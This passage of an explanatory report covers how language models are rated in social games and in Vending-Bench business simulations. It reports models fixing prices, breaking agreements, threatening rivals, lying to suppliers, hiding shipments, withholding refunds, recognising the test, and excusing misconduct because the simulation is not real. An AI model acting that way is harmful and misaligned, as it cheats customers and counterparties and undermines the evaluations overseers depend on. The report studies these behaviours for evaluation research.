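| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −3.67 | 96 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | −5.23 | 50 |
| Grok 4 | −5.28 | 39 |
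| GPT-5 mini | −6.78 | 0 |

Both methods ranked the models in the same order. With eight seats per game, each model played about 31,000 times on average, so luck in drawing roles mostly evened out. Separating the roles is more useful for finding specific weaknesses. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning did poorly as the seer, which suggests that they struggled to share what they knew without attracting suspicion.

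The gaps are much smaller than in chess, where the best model led the weakest by 1,325 Elo points. A lead of 151 points corresponds to an expected score of 70%. One likely reason for the smaller gaps is that a single player among eight has limited influence on which side wins.

The researchers also measured how a team's win rate changed when one model replaced another in the same role, a method similar to the credit calculation in Hanabi. Gemini 3 Pro Preview raised the team's win rate in every role, whichever model it replaced. GPT-5 mini and the two Grok models were generally weak teammates. Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect depended on its role and the model it replaced.

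These results don't show what the better models did differently. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues tried to measure social behaviour more directly, but found little difference between models. All identified opponents' roles with a precision of about 65%, and their votes almost always agreed with the group's decision. Such measures can also mislead, because a seer who knows that someone is a werewolf may vote for another player to hide its own role, and a werewolf may sacrifice itself to help its partner win. Winning is therefore the better measure of success in Werewolf, but it doesn't show which skill produced the win.

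### Freezing the other players

Each win rate and rating above depends on the pool of opponents. In Secret Mafia, Phoebus had a rating of 13.9 in the unlimited division after winning 82.7% of its games, while RLGaming had a rating of 27.2 in the efficient division after winning 73.1%. The two divisions had different opponents, so neither the win rates nor the ratings show which agent was better.

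A reference population removes this problem. Melting Pot, which DeepMind released in 2021, applied the idea to agents trained by reinforcement learning in small video-game worlds. Each test contains focal agents, which are being evaluated, and background agents, which DeepMind trained and froze in advance. Developers may train their agents in the same worlds but not with the background agents. The focal agents are the majority in some tests, while in others a few of them join an established group of background agents and have to cope with its habits.

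The score is the average reward of the focal agents, so new entrants cannot change it. But it leaves out the background agents' rewards, so an agent that exploits the background agents can score as highly as one that cooperates and benefits everyone.

The Concordia contest at NeurIPS 2024 used focal and background agents in a similar way, but with language models that interacted through text. Its scenarios gave the agents partly shared and partly conflicting interests. According to *MINDGAMES*, the contest rated agents with TrueSkill. TrueSkill compares entrants with each other, so the final standings can be relative even when the background agents are fixed.

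The MindGames organisers built their own frozen set from the efficient division. It has three agents for Colonel Blotto, the prisoner's dilemma and Codenames, and four for Secret Mafia. They chose highly ranked agents that made relatively few errors, which excluded Order of the Phoenix. A developer can download the set and run a tournament of 198 games without the competition's server:

| Game | Games per newcomer | 95% margin of error for a win rate near 50% |
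|---|---|---|
| Colonel Blotto | 30 | ±18 points |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 36 | ±16 points |
| Codenames | 36 | ±16 points |
| Secret Mafia | 96 | ±10 points |

The schedule balances seats and opponents. The frozen agents keep their 2025 ratings and only the newcomer's rating changes, so developers who test at different times can compare their results. This also stops agents from raising their ratings by repeatedly beating weak agents that are always online, as happened in the open stage. The report for each newcomer lists its own errors and those of other agents next to its rating, so readers can see how many of its wins came from others' errors.

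Results against frozen agents still have sampling error. If two newcomers each play 30 games of Colonel Blotto and have win rates near 50%, those rates must differ by about 25 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. Illegal clues can also still affect Codenames results, because one of the game's three frozen agents gave them in a quarter of its games.

The set will also become outdated, because its members are small models from 2025. The organisers will need to add stronger agents once newcomers win almost every game, as with the anchor in The Token Games. Anyone can also download the current agents and train against them.

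### Familiar and unfamiliar opponents

He, Li and colleagues (2026) show how much training on social games can raise a model's score in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*. They used six games in which a majority tries to identify hidden opponents. They first trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to imitate stronger models' winning moves in three of the games. They then had it play those games against Gemma-3-27B, a larger model, and used reinforcement learning to train it on its wins and losses.

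The researchers tested the result on 720 fixed starting positions, using both familiar and new games and both Gemma and an opponent that had never appeared in training, Qwen3.8-27B:

| Games | Opponent | Before reinforcement learning | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Familiar | 56.7% | 81.1% | 24.4 |
| New | Familiar | 39.7% | 54.4% | 14.7 |
| Familiar | New | 46.4% | 57.2% | 10.8 |
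| New | New | 31.9% | 37.5% | 5.6 |

The model improved in all four settings, but the gain against a new opponent in new games was less than a quarter of the gain in the training conditions. A tester who used only Gemma and the three training games would have greatly overestimated the model's general progress.

The gains also depended on which side Qwen3-4B played. When it played for the majority, its win rate rose by about 16 or 17 points against either opponent. It learned to coordinate votes and to vote more often for actual hidden opponents, which helps against many kinds of opponent. When it played for the hidden side, its win rate rose from 51.9% to 74.4% against Gemma but stayed at 37.5% against the new opponent. It had learned to accuse innocent players more often and to tell fewer outright lies. He and colleagues suggest that these methods of deception were adapted to Gemma.

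Comparing the trained Qwen3-4B with GPT-5-mini, a stronger model, shows how familiarity with an opponent could distort a ranking. In the training games against Gemma, Qwen3-4B won 81.1% of the time and GPT-5-mini won 64.4%. But in 17 competitive games against nine ranked models, GPT-5-mini had the higher Elo rating, 1,122 to 1,060. The wider test used more games as well as more opponents, so familiarity with Gemma may account for only part of the reversal.

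Longer training made the problem worse. After 240 updates instead of 180, the win rate against Gemma rose to 85.6% in familiar games but fell from 54.4% to 44.7% in new ones. The 54.4% may be too high, because the researchers chose the version of the model that did best in the new games. A second training run of the same length reached 38.1% in new games, slightly below its starting point. Ten shorter or lighter runs averaged 45.8%.

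Only part of the improvement came from learning how Gemma plays. A version trained only against itself won 68.6% of the familiar games against Gemma after 40 updates, up from 56.7%. He and colleagues recommend training with more varied opponents. Testers can make a frozen population harder to learn by keeping its members private, as researchers did with the human stand-ins for Hanabi. Melting Pot relies on developers to obey its rule against training with the background agents, which DeepMind released publicly.

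### Whether an advantage carries over to other games

If success in games reflects a general ability, a model that does well in some games should usually do well in others. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogames* with ten strategy board games, including *Splendor*, *Carcassonne* and *Ark Nova*. Twelve entrants played 480 three-player matches. Each entrant was a language model with its harness, the software that manages its tools and memory. An entrant's score was the share of opponents it finished ahead of, with half credit for ties.

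The researchers left out each of the ten games in turn, ranked the entrants by their average score in the other nine, and compared this ranking with the results of the omitted game. On average, the ranking put 83.9% of pairs in the right order, when guessing would give 50%, so an advantage usually carried over to the omitted game. Some of this agreement was easy to achieve because the entrants differed widely, with average scores from 16.0% to 75.6%. But each entrant played only 12 matches per game, and the resulting noise would tend to lower the measured agreement.

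Scores also varied widely between games. GPT-5.6 Terra averaged 50.2% overall, but scored 75.0% across *Century: Spice Road*, *Brass: Birmingham* and *Ark Nova*, and 36.8% across *Azul*, *Harmonies* and *Carcassonne*, in which players arrange pieces in space. Qwen3.8-Max scored 91.7% in *Carcassonne* and 37.5% in *Ark Nova* with the same harness.

Changing the harness, the software that supports a model, could matter as much as changing the model, so a ranking of models can partly reflect differences in their harnesses. Qwen3.8-Max averaged 58.3% with one harness and 70.2% with another. In a separate comparison with the same opponents and starting positions, switching harnesses raised its score in *Splendor* from 33.3% to 91.7%. That comparison had only six matched scenarios, and the result was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the true effect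 may be much smaller.

Players in these games compete but cannot talk or negotiate. A search program without a language model, which simulates how a game might continue and guesses hidden information, scored 44.6% in a separate set of matches against the language models. This was higher than the average scores of five of the twelve entrants, although the program did not face exactly the same opponents. Zhang and colleagues' results are thus good evidence that general strategic ability carries over between board games, but they cannot show whether skill at persuasion or deception does.

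MindGames offers a small comparison that includes communication. Five agents in its efficient division played Colonel Blotto, the prisoner's dilemma and Codenames, which gives ten pairs of agents to compare. The Colonel Blotto and prisoner's dilemma rankings put eight of the pairs in the same order. The Codenames ranking agrees with each of the others on only five pairs, the number expected by chance. The Codenames ratings were close together and depended partly on illegal clues, so this result does not show that cooperation and competition require separate abilities. It also does not support treating a high rank in one social game as a measure of general social skill.

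## A simulated business run alone and against rivals

Two tests give language models nearly the same task with and without other agents, much as the 2012 experiment did with six simple programs. In Vending-Bench 2, a model runs a simulated vending machine business alone for a year. In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and compete for customers. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company, introduced both tests in November 2025 and gives the rules on its web page *Vending-Bench 2*. Both scores are in dollars, but only the solo score is absolute, because a model's Arena score also depends on its rivals.

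### A year with one vending machine

The model starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day. It finds wholesalers on the internet, orders by email, moves the deliveries from storage to the machine and sets the prices. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. The run ends early if the model fails to pay the fee for more than ten days in a row. A model that did nothing would run out of money after 250 days, and its run would end soon afterwards.

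Some suppliers try to cheat, for example by quoting unreasonable prices or offering one deal and then switching to a worse one. Honest suppliers also bargain hard. Deliveries may arrive late, a trusted supplier may close, and customers may demand refunds. Under the instructions, only the year-end bank balance counts.

The score is the average final balance over five runs, because a single mistake can ruin a simulated year. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) tested models on an earlier version of the test and found that every model had some runs that went wrong. The models misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in irrelevant chains of thought from which they rarely recovered.

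Suppliers and customers respond to the model, but they are part of the test, like the fixed adversary in Schaul and colleagues' games. No other entrant can affect them, so the solo score is absolute.

It also leaves room for much higher scores. GPT-6 Astra leads with $15,515, while Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000.

Much of the difference between models comes from ordinary business skills. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) explains why Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse than Opus 4.7. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers, accepted prices about twice as high and often left its machine mostly empty.

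An absolute score can still reflect something other than business skill. Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report. The model recognised the test and remembered details from the paper about it. It suspected that a supplier's closure was a trap and that customers' complaints were test questions. It also placed only orders too small for wholesale prices. Its suspicion may have made it too cautious, but weak bargaining also hurt its result.

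### The same business with competitors

In the Arena, each model has its own machine and its own score. The models can email each other, trade goods and send money. They know that their competitors are AI models, but human pseudonyms hide which model is which.

The table shows two sets of Arena games from 2026. The solo balances all come from Andon Labs, whose *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives both the solo balances and the Arena results for the three newer models. The July Arena balances come from TechFeed, a Japanese technology site summarising another outlet's report.

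| Arena games | Model | Alone | In the Arena | Arena as a share of solo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | about $7,000 | 63% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | about $7,400 | 77% |
| July | Kimi K3 | Not in the top ten | about $3,200 | |
| September | GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | 73% |
| September | Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | 75% |
| September | Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | 88% |

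Some news reports confused Opus 5's two July scores. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) and Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) both gave $11,182 as its balance in the Arena competition, but that was its average when run alone. In the Arena, it earned about $4,200 less and finished second.

One pair of models changes places in each set of games. Opus 5 leads GPT-5.6 Sol when each runs alone but trails it in the Arena, and the same is true of Grok 4.7 and Opus 5.5. Neither reversal is statistically reliable. Alone, Opus 5 leads by about $1,560, but the published margins are ±$2,094 for Opus 5 and ±$1,338 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Whether these margins are standard deviations, standard errors or 95% intervals, the lead is not statistically significant. The Arena gap is only about $400, from six games.

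The September reversal is even weaker. Grok 4.7 leads by $1,302 when run alone, over six runs per model, and trails by $164 in the Arena, over four games. If two models' balances were independent and each had a standard deviation of $2,000 across games, a tester would need about 390 games to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of $400 at the usual 5% significance level. A solo year with Opus 5.5 costs $476 in fees, so 390 games at that price would cost about $186,000 for that one model.

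GPT-6 Sol's first place is more convincing because it led by about $2,400 on average in the Arena and $3,900 when run alone. Its three wins in four Arena games are weak evidence on their own, since if three models were equally good, one of them would win at least three of the four games about a third of the time. At the other end of the ranking, Opus 4.8 did badly alone and also lost to Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in the Arena. The results suggest that large differences in business skill carry over to competition, while the order of closely matched models remains uncertain.

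### Why a score in dollars can be relative

A dollar is worth the same in every Arena game, and a final balance of $500 always means that the model ended with what it started with. The scale therefore has a fixed unit and zero and needs no anchor, but a model's score still depends on the pool of rivals.

Suppose two identical sellers buy drinks at $1.50 each. Their 200 customers always choose the cheaper seller and split equally if the prices are the same. If both sellers charge $2.50, each makes $1 on each of 100 drinks, for a profit of $100.

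Then one seller cuts its price to $2.49. It attracts all 200 customers and earns $198, while the other earns nothing. The other seller responds with a lower price, and they keep undercutting each other until both charge $1.90. They share the customers again, but each earns only $40.

| | First seller | Second seller |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge $2.50 | $100 | $100 |
| The first charges $2.49 | $198 | $0 |
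| Both charge $1.90 | $40 | $40 |

The sellers are equally skilled, and each buys and stocks drinks as well in the last row as in the first. If one laboratory reported the $100 and another the $40, readers might conclude that the first had tested a much better model.

A better seller can also look worse in this example. Suppose a third seller is better at bargaining and buys its drinks for $1.30. In a price war at $1.90, it earns 60 cents on each of its 100 drinks, or $60. This is $20 more than an ordinary seller would earn in that war, but $40 less than an ordinary seller earns when both sellers charge $2.50.

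Opus 5.5 earned about $1,100 more in its Arena games than Opus 5 did in July, but about $1,900 less when run alone. These results do not show that Opus 5.5 is better at competing, because the two models faced different rivals. Opus 5 played against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, while Opus 5.5 played against GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7.

Opus 5.5 kept 88% of its solo balance in the Arena, the highest share in the table. This share doesn't measure a model's social skill either, because it also depends on how aggressively rivals cut prices. In the example, a price war reduces both sellers' earnings by 60% however well they understand each other.

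### Price-fixing and broken agreements

The sellers in the example could each earn $100 instead of $40 by agreeing to keep their prices at $2.50. The gain comes entirely from the customers, who pay 60 cents more for each of 200 drinks, or $120 in total. Unlike poker players, sellers in the Arena can all raise their scores at once, because customers have no score.

Models in the Arena often make such agreements. In one game described by Andon Labs, Opus 4.8 agreed to fix prices and raised the price of its main drinks by about 34%. If a seller buys a drink for $1.50 and sells it for $2.00, that increase would raise the profit from $0.50 to $1.18. Opus 4.8 also threatened other sellers with a price war if they didn't keep to agreed prices.

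A price agreement raises scores only while the sellers keep to it. In *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, Сизов (2026) describes a July game in which the models were buying drinks for $1.50 and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell them for less than $2.15. When the others accepted, Sol immediately charged $2.14. It gave up one cent of profit per bottle, and Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus 5 accused Sol of manipulation and matched the new price. Sol then asked the simulated management to punish Opus 5 for breaking the agreement. Management sent the same automatic reply to every complaint and never intervened.

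Opus 5 then broke the rules most often. It suggested that each seller offer different products, then rejected another minimum price because it might violate the Sherman Act, the US law against cartels. Later it offered a truce while planning to keep undercutting its rivals on the most profitable products. TechFeed reports that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. It waited a week to tell Kimi K3 that it had abandoned an agreement between them. Opus 5 also became a wholesaler and offered a rival bulk discounts if the rival followed its retail prices.

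Opus 5 also saved money on refunds. It paid customers only $8.54 over six games, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655, or about $109 a game, according to TechRepublic. Sol still finished first. The difference, about $108 a game, is small compared with balances of more than $7,000, but it is about a quarter of the gap between the two models. If Opus 5 had paid as much as Sol, it would have treated customers better but scored lower.

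Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes five Arena games between Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Fable 5 was the only model that proposed fixing prices, but it still finished last. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals and GPT-5.5 never did.

Five games is a small sample, so the company also ran other business simulations. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally likely to collude, a gap at least this large would still arise by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, which gave it more opportunities to collude. But its emails were also more than twice as likely to be attempts to coordinate with rivals, so the number of emails does not explain the whole difference.

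In the September games, the models earned high balances without cartels. Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times, and neither of its rivals colluded. Together, the three models finished with about $26,600, compared with about $17,600 for the three in July, when Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in every game. This doesn't mean that cartels reduce profits, because the models were different and many July agreements collapsed. To estimate how much collusion adds, a tester could run the same models with and without the ability to email each other.

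The September models avoided cartels but were still dishonest. In a solo run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a new supplier that it was paying $1.00, and the supplier matched the false price. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never been charged for, and Grok 4.7 made it a policy to hide duplicate shipments. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had access to the correct figure when it wrote the statement, or if its reasoning showed that it had deliberately invented the number. A high solo balance, although an absolute score, can therefore also come from undesirable behaviour.

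### Whether dealing with rivals is the skill being tested

A defender of the Arena could reply that competitors are a normal part of business. A seller that predicts a price cut, negotiates a good deal or recognises an unreliable partner has a useful skill that the solo test cannot measure. Under Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo's definition, even successful price-fixing counts as social intelligence, because the definition is based only on the agent's reward.

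This is a good reason to include rivals and not to dismiss Arena scores merely because they are relative. But the final balance doesn't show how a model earned its money. In the example, a seller that always charges $2.50 and never reads its email earns $100 if its rival does the same, even though it negotiated nothing. A skilled negotiator whose rival rejects every offer may earn only $40.

The balance also doesn't show whether cooperation was useful or harmful. Suppose the two sellers in the price war order their drinks together and get a bulk price of $1.30 per drink. At a retail price of $1.90, each now earns $60 instead of $40, and customers pay no more than before. If the sellers instead keep paying $1.50 per drink and agree to raise the retail price to $2.10, each also earns $60, but only because customers pay more. Reporting retail prices, refunds and broken agreements alongside the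 balances would help testers tell such cases apart.

A tester could measure how well a model handles rivals by placing it with several frozen sellers, which would act like a reference population. One might keep its agreements, another might break them and a third might ignore all messages. Comparing the model's results with each seller would show whether it adapts to its rivals. The tester could also ban price-fixing and enforce the ban, so that models that refuse to collude are not at a disadvantage.

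The models may behave differently in a real business than they did in the Arena. Opus 4.8 reasoned that the simulation allowed sellers to coordinate prices, and Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were simulated. Opus 4.8 also sometimes rejected collusion to avoid a possible penalty. In a newer test, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI models compete for profit with real businesses, so they can't use the excuse that nobody outside the simulation can be harmed.
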